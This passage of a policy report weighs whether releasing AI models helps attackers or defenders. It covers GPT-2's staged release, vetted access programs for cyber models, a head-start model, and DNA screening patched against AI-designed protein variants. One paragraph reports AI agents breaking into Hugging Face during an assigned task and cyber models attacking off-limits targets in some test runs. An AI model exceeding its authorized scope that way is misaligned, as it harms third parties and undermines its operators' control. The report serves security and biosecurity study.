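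One criterion is distribution control, meaning how much the developer controls who can use the model. OpenAI first gave GPT-4 to approved developers and then widened access, so it could watch what happened and adjust. The weights of BLOOM, another large language model, were openly available from the start. Another criterion is reach and integration, meaning how many devices can run the model and how easily it fits into other software. Corsi and colleagues give the example of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It was small enough to spread easily and became the basis of WormGPT, a tool for cybercriminals.

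Wide reach helps defenders as well as attackers, since a model that runs on a phone could warn the phone's owner about fraudulent messages. Tight limits on distribution can keep a powerful model from helping either side much. Neither property favors defense by itself, so an assessor has to find out who can use the model and who can't.

### Questions for a reviewer

The table turns these factors into questions about one threat, one baseline and one period. The middle column gives the answer that favors defense, other things being equal.

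| Question | Answer favoring defense | Can a reviewer know before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers soon have an equal capability anyway? | Yes | Partly. Public models are visible, secret projects are not |
| Can the likely attackers run and use the model? | Few can | Mostly, from trials and hardware needs |
| How much must attackers add to do harm? | A lot | Mostly, though later tools may change the answer |
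| Would defenders have the capability or the warning anyway? | No | Mostly, by asking them |
| Can defenders run the model and trust its results? | Most can | Partly, from trials on real systems |
| How many more people will work on a fix? | Many | Partly. Commitments are visible, results are not |
| Does an effective fix exist? | Yes, and it has survived testing | Yes if somebody has built it, otherwise no |
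| How cheaply and quickly will the fix spread? | Automatically, within days | Mostly, from the uptake of earlier fixes |
| Can defenders cover nearly all the weak points? | Yes | Rarely. Nobody knows how many flaws remain |
| Can the developer limit access and withdraw it? | Yes, without shutting out defenders | Yes |
| Whom does easy integration help more? | Defenders | Partly, from similar earlier models |

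Before releasing a model, a developer can answer most questions about what attackers can already do. The least certain answers are about what defenders will achieve after release, and a case for release usually depends on them. A developer can honestly believe that publication will lead to better defenses, but it cannot check until it has published.

### GPT-2 and Grover, 2019

The oldest well-documented case for testing these questions is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI announced the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) but withheld it, warning that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It published a much smaller 124-million-parameter version instead. OpenAI was not sure this was the right decision and knew that other researchers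 could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

Much of the academic reaction to GPT-2 was hostile. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported complaints within days that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected that such models were not dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that when Socher's own team published such a model, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued for openness on the grounds that researchers needed access to prepare defenses.

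A team at the University of Washington made a similar case for Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news. Rowan Zellers, one of its developers, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the danger was limited for now. Propagandists need text that stays on message, and getting it from Grover still took a lot of human work. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build something bigger. Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 percent accuracy, depending on the assumptions about the adversary. The team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied, then released it openly some months later. Zellers was not satisfied with this vetting, which was slow and followed rules the team had invented.

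The critics were right that GPT-2 was easy to replicate. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done it. The two master's students at Brown published their replication between then and OpenAI's release of its own full model in November. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) estimates that the computing cost about $50,000 and stresses that the students had no experience with language models. But they started from Grover's published code, and Google provided the computing. Their replication showed how little skill was needed once another team had published its code. It is weaker evidence about what an attacker could have done alone.

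The claim that somebody else would publish anyway held up less well. Several organizations could have released a full-sized equivalent, but none had as of OpenAI's August report. The company Hugging Face and the Grover team had explicitly adopted staged release, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a smaller version of its own generator. OpenAI's restraint may have influenced them, and for about six months no equivalent release made that restraint pointless.

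The case for openness depended on detection being easier than it turned out to be. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. Suppose a website receives a million human posts and 10,000 generated ones. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the generated posts but also wrongly flag 50,000 human ones. At 99.9 percent, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 1,000. Also, when Grover's developers used its detector to filter its articles, the ones that passed were harder to detect, unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them.

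OpenAI released versions of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. When it released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small increase over the 774-million version as a reason to publish the full model. The increase over the 355-million version was more than four times as large, so the choice of baseline mattered here too.

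The case does not show that OpenAI's fears were exaggerated. The full model was not generally available until November, so the nine quiet months were mostly evidence about smaller models. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and people who had downloaded the weights could run them without its knowledge. The case also does not show that caution prevented harm, since nobody could observe what an immediate release would have done. Nor does it show that openness produced good defenses, because Grover performed well in its developers' tests but those tests did not establish that it could protect a newspaper or a social network.

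In February 2019 a reviewer could have answered several of the table's questions fairly well, including how hard the model was to replicate and how much work a propagandist would still have to do. Over the following months, it became clearer that the model's text would be hard to detect. OpenAI released the model in stages, which gave it time to learn this before the final decision, but it then published the full model without an adequate detector.

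### The missing weights

The main weakness of these criteria is that they have no weights. Two careful reviewers of GPT-2 in August 2019 could agree on every fact and still reach opposite decisions. Both might give cheap replication a score of 3 in favor of release and poor detection a score of 2 against. A reviewer who counts them equally would get 3 − 2 = +1 and publish, while one who thinks detection matters twice as much would get 3 − 4 = −1 and withhold. Nothing in the framework shows that either is wrong. Shevlane and Dafoe left the measuring and weighing to later policy work, and Corsi and colleagues left measurable indicators to future research. Commey combines attackers' substitutes, defenders' coverage and the deployment of protections in one model, but only with illustrative rates.

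Adding up scores is also a poor method, because some of the factors depend on one another. If no fix exists, the cost of distributing one doesn't matter. Multiplying such factors and using the result in the estimate of expected harm would be better. Suppose a release gives defenders a 50 percent chance of finding a fix they would otherwise lack, the fix would reach 40 percent of the targets in time, and it would stop 90 percent of attacks on those targets. The release then prevents, on average, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If it changes nothing else about the attacks, it favors defense as long as the number of attempts rises by less than about 22 percent.

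Reviewers can still disagree about every one of these numbers. Records of earlier updates can help settle whether the fix would reach 40 percent of targets or 10 percent, but not whether detection "matters twice as much." Other numbers will have no such records, just as nobody in February 2019 could have looked up how well detectors would cope with GPT-2.

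## Choosing who gets the model first, and for how long

The same model can favor defense in one release form and offense in another, so evaluators have to state which model and which form their verdict covers. Anthropic offers some of its models in two forms at once.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public version of Claude Opus 5.5 has safeguards that block most cybersecurity work, while security professionals who pass a check can use the same model with fewer blocks. The public version is little help to either someone breaking into a hospital's network or the hospital's security staff. The vetted version is far more useful to anyone who gets it, so whether it favors defense or offense depends on how well Anthropic can keep attackers from getting access.

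The blocks also hinder defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many of them were facing high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026. An attacker and a defender may both ask whether a flaw is exploitable, and a filter that checks only the request has to help both or refuse both. Differential access means giving defenders earlier, cheaper or less restricted use of a model than the public gets. It avoids the filter's problem by checking who is asking.

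### Three approaches to differential access

*Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes three approaches to access, which become more restrictive as models get better at hacking.

The least restrictive approach, Promote Access, is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes the model widely available and encourages important defenders to adopt it. Its main advantage is that it can reach more defenders. A small water company may never apply to a vetting program, but it might buy a security tool that a supplier has built on an open model.

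Under Manage Access, which is for medium-risk capabilities, the developer limits distribution and gives some defenders priority. This seems well suited to keeping the model from attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, because a criminal group that couldn't build the model may also have trouble passing an identity check.

Deny by Default restricts higher-risk capabilities to a few selected defenders. A few defenders can still do a lot of good if they maintain software that millions of people use. IAPS wants some defenders to have access even in the most restrictive case, so this approach differs from withholding the model.

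IAPS also advises developers to consider a defender's maturity and role. A power company with nobody to install fixes will gain little from a long list of flaws.

The choice also depends on the baseline. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, Deny by Default mostly deprives defenders.

### OpenAI's vetted-access programs

OpenAI, for example, manages access through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it introduced in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organizations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). In April, OpenAI added tiers and began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*).

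Daybreak has had two main tiers since August, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters OpenAI normally runs around them. OpenAI recommends this tier to most defenders for work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research, including authorized attempts to break into systems.

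OpenAI measured how often different versions completed requests for advanced security work that could also help an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with the public safeguards and 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue. Removing the filters made little difference because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and offers under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. It refused far less often than Sol, but its overall capability was similar. OpenAI gave both models the same cybersecurity risk rating, "High", and GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on one test of finding and reporting flaws.

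OpenAI initially offered its newest cyber model to fewer customers than its older one. It released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026, and rated it "Critical", its highest level. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that only a select group of customers in the Daybreak Red tier could use it at first, and that requests sent directly from customers' own software had to come from approved networks by default. OpenAI planned to extend access to the whole tier over the following weeks, and in the meantime was opening the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every customer in the tier.

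Organizations apply through a form and accept OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*. They may use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorized security work, and may give access only to staff who need it. They can't share or resell access, and they must report any suspected unauthorized use. OpenAI can suspend their access without a refund. If somebody uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover any resulting third-party claims, without the usual limit on its liability. A separate version of the addendum for governments excludes offensive operations. Since September 1, OpenAI has also required individual users to have hardware security keys, which make stolen passwords much less useful.

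These terms give an honest company good reasons to be careful, but they do less to deter a criminal who lies on the form and doesn't expect to be caught. OpenAI acknowledges on the application page that the checks cannot prevent all misuse.

Anthropic has had three access tiers since October. According to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, the lowest is for defensive work by companies, public bodies and universities, and the middle tier also allows simulated attacks. The highest is for selected organizations that test the protections of systems such as power grids and interbank payments, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet new applicants.

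### Who gets left out

R Street, a free-market think tank, objects that tiers favor large firms. Far more organizations need to defend themselves than any developer can vet, so some will have to wait, and those tend to be small. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview began with about 50 organizations, grew to about 200, and heavily favored larger and well-known companies. Many of the same organizations were on OpenAI's list for GPT-5.5-Cyber. R Street also worries that if officials or a few developers decide who gets the best tools, companies will spend money on lawyers and lobbyists that they could have spent on security.

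Giving a large firm access can protect people who have none. OpenAI's early work with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Riley reports that Mozilla has since released fixes for many of them. Those fixes protect everyone who installs the update, so choosing Mozilla over a thousand small businesses that use Firefox makes sense if the aim is to repair Firefox. But that choice doesn't help a small business that wrote its own software or a hospital that set up its network badly.

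Developers have also tried to bring in smaller defenders. OpenAI says advanced defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few," and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships for organizations that protect essential services. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free security scans from its strongest models and started a program that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. The engineers may matter more than the discounts, since a small utility usually lacks people as well as money. These announcements of spending and services don't yet show how many small defenders are better protected.

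R Street has a stronger argument about who makes the choice. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners that the Trump administration had approved. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this process should not "become the long-term default." Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The directive was meant to keep the models from attackers, but defenders in the United States and allied countries lost access to them too.

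R Street prefers open, market-based access. It imagines a bank and an attacker with the same advanced model, and expects the bank to win because it can continuously scan its own source code and fix the flaws it finds. If that is right, defenders don't need a head start.

### A model of the head start

Landolt and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about equal access. In their model, a developer first chooses how many weeks defenders will have a new AI model before attackers do. Choosing zero weeks means releasing the model publicly. The developer can also impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous generation of AI.

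Defenders and attackers then race to act on the same software flaws. Defenders must find a flaw, then build, test and ship a fix, while attackers only have to find the flaw and turn it into a working attack. In each weekly round, each side can try one step on one flaw, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

The danger continues after a fix ships because people take time to install it. The assumed installation rate is about 11 percent of computers a week, based on an industry average of 63 days to repair a flaw. In the meantime, attackers can examine the fix to work out what it repairs.

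Damage in any week is proportional to the share of computers still unprotected. The developer tries to limit this damage, but loses something for every week it keeps the model from the public.

A simplified calculation for one flaw shows why the number of steps matters. If a step has probability *p* of succeeding each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, each side has a 31 percent chance per week of finding the flaw. Attackers then have a 26 percent chance of completing an attack. Defenders have a 31 percent chance of building a fix, a 37 percent chance of testing it successfully, and need one more week to ship it. The averages are:

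*attackers: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks*

*defenders: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks*

The table compares this with the other two options, in which one or both sides still use the older Claude Opus 4.6. The last column shows how often attackers would have a working attack in an earlier week than the fix ships, calculated from the same rates.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers ready | Fix shipped | Attackers finish first |
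|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 58% |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 69% |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 45% |

Public release speeds up both sides, but it increases the attackers' average lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If defenders get the model first, the fix ships about a week and a half before the attack is ready, on average. Attackers would still finish first 45 percent of the time, because either side can be lucky or unlucky at any step. This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the weeks people take to install the fix, attackers who learn from the fix, and any choice about which flaw to work on.

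In R Street's example, suppose the bank's access to its source code lets it find the flaw in the first week. By the same calculation, it would still need another 6.9 weeks, on average, to build, test and ship the fix, or 7.9 in all. Attackers using the same model would need 7.1. So finding flaws faster isn't enough if both sides start at the same time. R Street's argument is much stronger for code that nobody outside the bank has seen yet, since the bank can fix it before attackers start searching. But banks also depend on suppliers' software and open-source code, which attackers can search too.

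### What the full model found

The full model includes the features that this calculation leaves out. Landolt and colleagues applied it to five successive AI models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, giving attackers and defenders the same AI model each time. The frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Defenders' welfare barely improved, from −13.79 to −13.22, where −1 is the damage from one week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place.

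When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had only Opus 4.6, welfare improved to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. With two flaws, the developer's best window was 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, that window improved welfare by 3.48 and reduced attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

Because the success rates are uncertain, Landolt and colleagues also drew them at random 150 times for each step from one AI model to the next. Some period of early access was best in 80 to 95 percent of these trials, depending on the step. The share was highest for the step to Mythos Preview, which improved attackers' abilities the most. But the trials used only one flaw, and the median window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks (84 days), so the 95 percent figure isn't the probability that 168 days is right.

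The window also depends on the assumed harm from delay. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this, so they tried a range of values and used 0.05 per week in their main calculations, which means a week's delay does one-twentieth as much harm as a week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw. A higher value shortens the window. The harm to a developer, such as lost sales, may also be quite different from the harm to society, which includes everyone who could have used the model for something unrelated to security.

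The finding that early access helps defenders largely follows from this model's assumptions. Under those assumptions, keeping a better tool from attackers can't make them more successful, and giving one to defenders can't make them less successful, so early access must do at least as well as public release or an embargo if the harm from delay is ignored. The finding about equal access is more informative because it could have gone either way. It results from the difference in the number of steps and from slow installation, both of which are well grounded in how people repair software.

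The results were most sensitive to how quickly defenders build and test fixes. This suggests that a developer choosing recipients should consider who can repair software quickly, and that help testing fixes may be more useful than help finding more flaws.

### How much the assumptions matter

Five simulated experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, estimated each step's success rate from benchmark results. All five ran on the same language model, GPT-5.1, so they probably share many errors, and the spread between their estimates may understate the uncertainty.

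The conclusion about public release holds even if the estimates are moderately wrong. If every estimate for the steps after discovery shifted by one standard deviation in the defenders' favor, attackers would be ready in 8.8 weeks and defenders in 9.2, leaving attackers slightly ahead. The conclusion about early access is more sensitive to errors. If attackers using Opus 4.6 are one standard deviation better at building attacks than the panel thought, they need 10.1 weeks, and the defenders' average lead disappears. Early access would still be better than a public release, which would let attackers finish in 7.1 weeks.

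A bigger problem is the length of a round. Landolt and colleagues treat each round as a week so that the time for installing fixes matches industry data, but they don't tie the attackers' success rates to real time in any comparable way. The rate for working backward from a fix implies an average of about 3.4 weeks with Mythos Preview, yet they write in their introduction that this task now takes hours instead of days or weeks. If so, their model makes attackers far too slow at this step, and releasing a fix could almost immediately endanger people who haven't installed it. They say their model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

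The model also covers at most three flaws, because the calculation grows quickly with each one. Going from one flaw to two doubled the best window for Mythos Preview, from 12 weeks to 24. 정 reports that Anthropic counted more than 129,000 flaws found through its early-access program from April to July. Real defenders can work on many flaws in parallel, so the window wouldn't keep doubling, but they could easily run short of staff. The model also doesn't include several attackers working separately, any one of whom might finish unusually early.

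Another generous assumption in the model is that vetting is perfect, so no attacker gets the AI model before the window closes. If each approved organization instead had an independent 0.5 percent chance of letting an attacker in during that time, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22 percent with 50 organizations and 63 percent with 200. This makes the large-firm objection hard to answer fully, because admitting more small defenders also creates more ways in. Stolen weights would be much worse than a stolen account, which the developer can shut down and which lets in one intruder rather than every attacker.

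Honest customers can cause harm too if an AI agent does more than they asked. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned task. OpenAI later tested its cyber models on a difficult assignment surrounded by easy targets they were not supposed to attack. According to Riley, without added safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51 percent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did not do so in any observed run. Early access can therefore cause some harm even if every recipient is trustworthy. This harm belongs in the comparison, as a separate risk if it doesn't result from misuse.

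Finally, Landolt and colleagues assume that a public release gives attackers the AI model's full abilities. This assumption fits open weights better than a guarded service that blocks most cybersecurity work. They leave safeguards to future research, so their results don't show how making everyone else wait compares with offering a guarded public service alongside vetted access, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do.

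### How long a head start lasts

The head start also ends if attackers get an equally good model elsewhere. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited opportunity before advanced offensive abilities become widely available, but that description doesn't specify how long the window will last.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how such abilities spread as better hardware and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and the same budget buys a better model (the performance effect).

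Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At those rates, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $28 million a year later and $8 million after two years. Over Landolt and colleagues' 168 days, the cost would fall by only about 44 percent. Language models may improve at a different rate, but falling costs alone probably won't make a leading model affordable to ordinary criminals within half a year.

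Published weights can end the head start much sooner. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, though the lag may be shorter for some security tasks. R Street cites tests by Aisle, a startup that sells help fixing software flaws, in which all eight open-weight models tested detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. One of the eight was very small and cheap to run.

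Aisle's result is a reason not to assume that a restricted model has no substitute, but it doesn't show that the small models could replace Mythos Preview, because Aisle gave them the relevant code. Recognizing a flaw in a short passage is easier than finding it among millions of lines, and producing a working attack is a separate task. R Street also mentions a claim by the Japanese company Sakana AI that its Fugu system, which coordinates several models, matched Fable and Mythos. If that is true for finding and exploiting flaws, and attackers can use Fugu freely, the head start over attackers has already ended for those tasks.

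The defenders' head start lasts until the attackers named in the assessment can use something equally good. A rival's model doesn't end it if the rival also restricts access. Google, for instance, gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first in September 2026. A new closed model given to the same defenders may even extend their lead.

The simplified calculation shows roughly how much that date matters for one flaw. Suppose defenders ship a fix after 10.2 weeks and installing it everywhere takes nine more. If attackers get an equal model after 26 weeks, every computer already has the fix. If they get it after 13 weeks, only about 30 percent do. "Some months" could describe either lag, so an assessor needs a more precise estimate for the task in question.

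Defenders may be able to renew their head start by moving to a newer model each time attackers catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors in computing to keep discovering new capabilities first, and suggest using their models to find flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. The advantage shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling, because a better model then adds little. For software, this could be good news if defenders have fixed nearly all the flaws by then. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biotechnology, where offense may have such a large advantage that even a better model would not be an adequate defense.

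## DNA synthesis screening: a defense repaired after the design tools were public

Some biological defenses take years to develop, but DNA synthesis screening runs on software, so its developers can repair it with an update. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers described repairing a gap that AI protein design tools had opened. The tools were already public, so defenders had no head start over attackers.

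### How screening works

A designed protein starts as a text file whose letters stand for the protein's building blocks. To make the protein, a laboratory needs DNA that encodes it, which many laboratories order from a commercial supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key choke point for stopping misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material. Designs and design tools can spread freely online, but the DNA has to come from a company that can refuse the order or from a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

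Synthesis screening has gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University has warned that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other "sequences of concern". It compares both the DNA and the protein it would produce, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Close matches go to further review. The supplier also considers who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate, and whether their stated purpose is plausible. A match doesn't prove bad intent, because a vaccine developer may need part of a dangerous virus.

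In 2006, somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that did not vet the purchase adequately. Commercial suppliers began screening orders in the late 2000s. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, later set common standards, partly to stop customers from shopping around for a supplier that didn't screen.

Comparing sequences catches a dangerous sequence only if it resembles one in the database. Biological design tools make this less reliable because they can propose a protein with roughly the same shape as a known one but a rather different sequence.

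### The Paraphrase Project

Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described the problem in a technical report dated October 2023, then brought in people who could fix it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The project's web page mentions four commercial DNA synthesis companies as partners. The team included staff from the suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies and from organizations that develop screening software, such as Battelle and Aclid.

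The team used open-source protein design software that was already public to generate more than 75,000 variants of proteins of concern, which it compared to paraphrases of a text. It then ran the variants through four screening tools, which did not detect them reliably and missed thousands. The screening tools' developers then updated their software, and the team reported that the patched tools flagged 97 percent of the variants it judged most likely to work.

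The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. The study therefore showed that the software could miss a sequence, but not that the sequence would do any harm.

### What the 97 percent covers

The figure covers only those of the roughly 75,000 variants that computer predictions of their shape rated as more likely to keep the original protein's function. Concentrating on these makes sense because a variant that does nothing is no threat, and flagging it wastes a reviewer's time. But a protein can have the right predicted shape and still not function, so the remaining 3 percent could include no working toxins. A few of the variants that the predictions rated as unlikely to function might also turn out to work.

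Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, an outside scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, considers the risk serious but points out that turning a computer design into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the worrying designs may be impractical to make. Krasnogor is also chief technology officer of a biotechnology company.

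Later laboratory work supports this caution. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers redesigned harmless proteins and tested them in the laboratory. The results suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that still work and also differ enough from the originals to evade the patched software. This is the most reassuring evidence so far, though it might not apply to every dangerous protein or to newer design tools.

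The 2026 study also tested the patched software on a harder task, detecting variants that had been split into pieces. Two of the four tools performed well without any changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. Wittmann and colleagues concluded that the software would still probably flag orders from a determined adversary. However, they had chosen variants that at least three of the four tools had already detected when whole, so the results have little bearing on the variants that the tools had originally missed.

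The tools also differed considerably, so a supplier can't assume its own software performs as well as the headline figure. The tools' developers helped write both studies. That was probably unavoidable, since nobody else could have patched the software, but independent tests would be better evidence.

Interpreting the 97 percent detection rate also requires knowing the false alarm rate. In the 2026 study, one of the original tools flagged too many harmless sequences. If an update raised the false alarm rate by one percentage point, a supplier with 100,000 legitimate orders a year would have another 1,000 to review, and a small company might review them carelessly.

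### The design tools, the patch and the paper

The design tools, the patch and the paper were separate releases by different people, so each needs its own baseline for judging whether it favored defense. In all three cases, the threat is that somebody orders a disguised version of a known dangerous protein from a supplier that screens orders.

Publishing the protein design tools, rather than withholding them, gave attackers a possible way past DNA synthesis screening. It also let Wittmann and Horvitz discover the gap, but this is not much of a benefit, because the gap would not have existed without the tools. Publication therefore probably favored offense until the patch arrived, though perhaps only slightly, because turning a design into a working protein is hard. The patch has since removed most of the added risk.

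Releasing the design tools would look better if attackers were about to get equally good ones anyway, because defenders would then have needed public tools, or at least early access to them, to prepare. By 2023 nobody could undo the release, and the useful question was what to do about screening software written before the tools existed.

The patch is the easiest case to judge. Compared with leaving the software alone, it makes an attack less likely to succeed and gives the attacker almost nothing, because the developers could update their own tools without publishing how the new checks worked. The main drawback is the extra work from any false alarms.

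In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the patch is much closer to a software fix than to a vaccine. An effective solution existed, and a handful of developers could build it. It was also cheap to adopt, because suppliers could update their screening software without new machines or new chemistry. Unlike with master-key locks, a few organizations could improve the checks on a large number of orders.

The team withheld details of the weakness until the patches were in place. This resembles coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling everyone else. The delay was worthwhile but did not guarantee safety, because the design tools were public and an attacker could have noticed the same weakness at any time. Nearly two years passed between the internal report and the article in *Science*, and outsiders cannot know whether anyone else found the weakness during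 that time.

Publishing the paper still carried some risk, because its most sensitive data and code would have helped someone trying to evade screening. *Science* accepted a compromise known as tiered access. The article is public, but the Geneva-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the sensitive material and reviews who is asking for it and why before granting access. Restrictions are tighter for more hazardous material. Wittmann and colleagues also had IBBIS control access to the data from their 2026 study.

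Tiered access almost certainly favors defense compared with publishing everything. Developers of screening software can get what they need to test their products, and an anonymous attacker can't simply download it. Publication was probably also better than patching quietly and publishing nothing. Silence would have given attackers less reason to look for the weakness, but it would also have left every supplier and software developer outside the project unaware that they had a problem, and those suppliers most needed the warning. Officials would also have had less reason to test for the weakness.

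Tiered access makes the research harder to verify, because outsiders can't check the sensitive parts without applying. IBBIS, the gatekeeper, also took part in the research, so it is not wholly independent of the people whose results a critic might want to examine. A journal or research team copying the arrangement might do better to appoint a gatekeeper with no stake in the findings.

### Suppliers that do not screen

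A better screening tool helps only at companies that screen their orders. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly did, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

How much the patch helps depends on whether the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of suppliers screen and that the patch raises their detection rate from 60 to 97 percent. For an attacker who picks a supplier at random, the chance of detection rises from 48 to 78 percent. Also raising the share of suppliers that screen to 95 percent would bring it to 92 percent. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them, so the chance of detection is zero with or without the patch.

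This is why *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" among the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, meaning that policies and disclosures should leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Two other goals are for more than 80 percent of suppliers and makers of benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Meeting both targets would still leave some suppliers open to an attacker who found them.

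Ambiguity about which suppliers screen is hard to rely on, though, because honest buyers need to know which ones meet the standard. The new US policy will create a public list of those suppliers. A company's absence from the list won't prove that it doesn't screen, but the list will make it easier for an attacker to find one that doesn't.

Cost is becoming a weaker excuse for not screening DNA orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents a free, automated system that can also run on benchtop machines. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) argue that free tools have made compliance much cheaper, and cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. That ratio is much less certain than it looks, because such estimates depend heavily on how likely one thinks a deliberate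 attack is. The finding that compliance is cheap doesn't depend on the likelihood of an attack.

Even so, a supplier that screens has to pay staff to review orders and may lose impatient customers to one that doesn't. Rules that apply to every supplier would remove that disadvantage. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

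### The rules in late 2026

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all acted, but none of them yet requires every supplier to screen.

| Place | Main measure | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must buy from approved suppliers | Issued on November 5, 2026, with full force from October 2027 |
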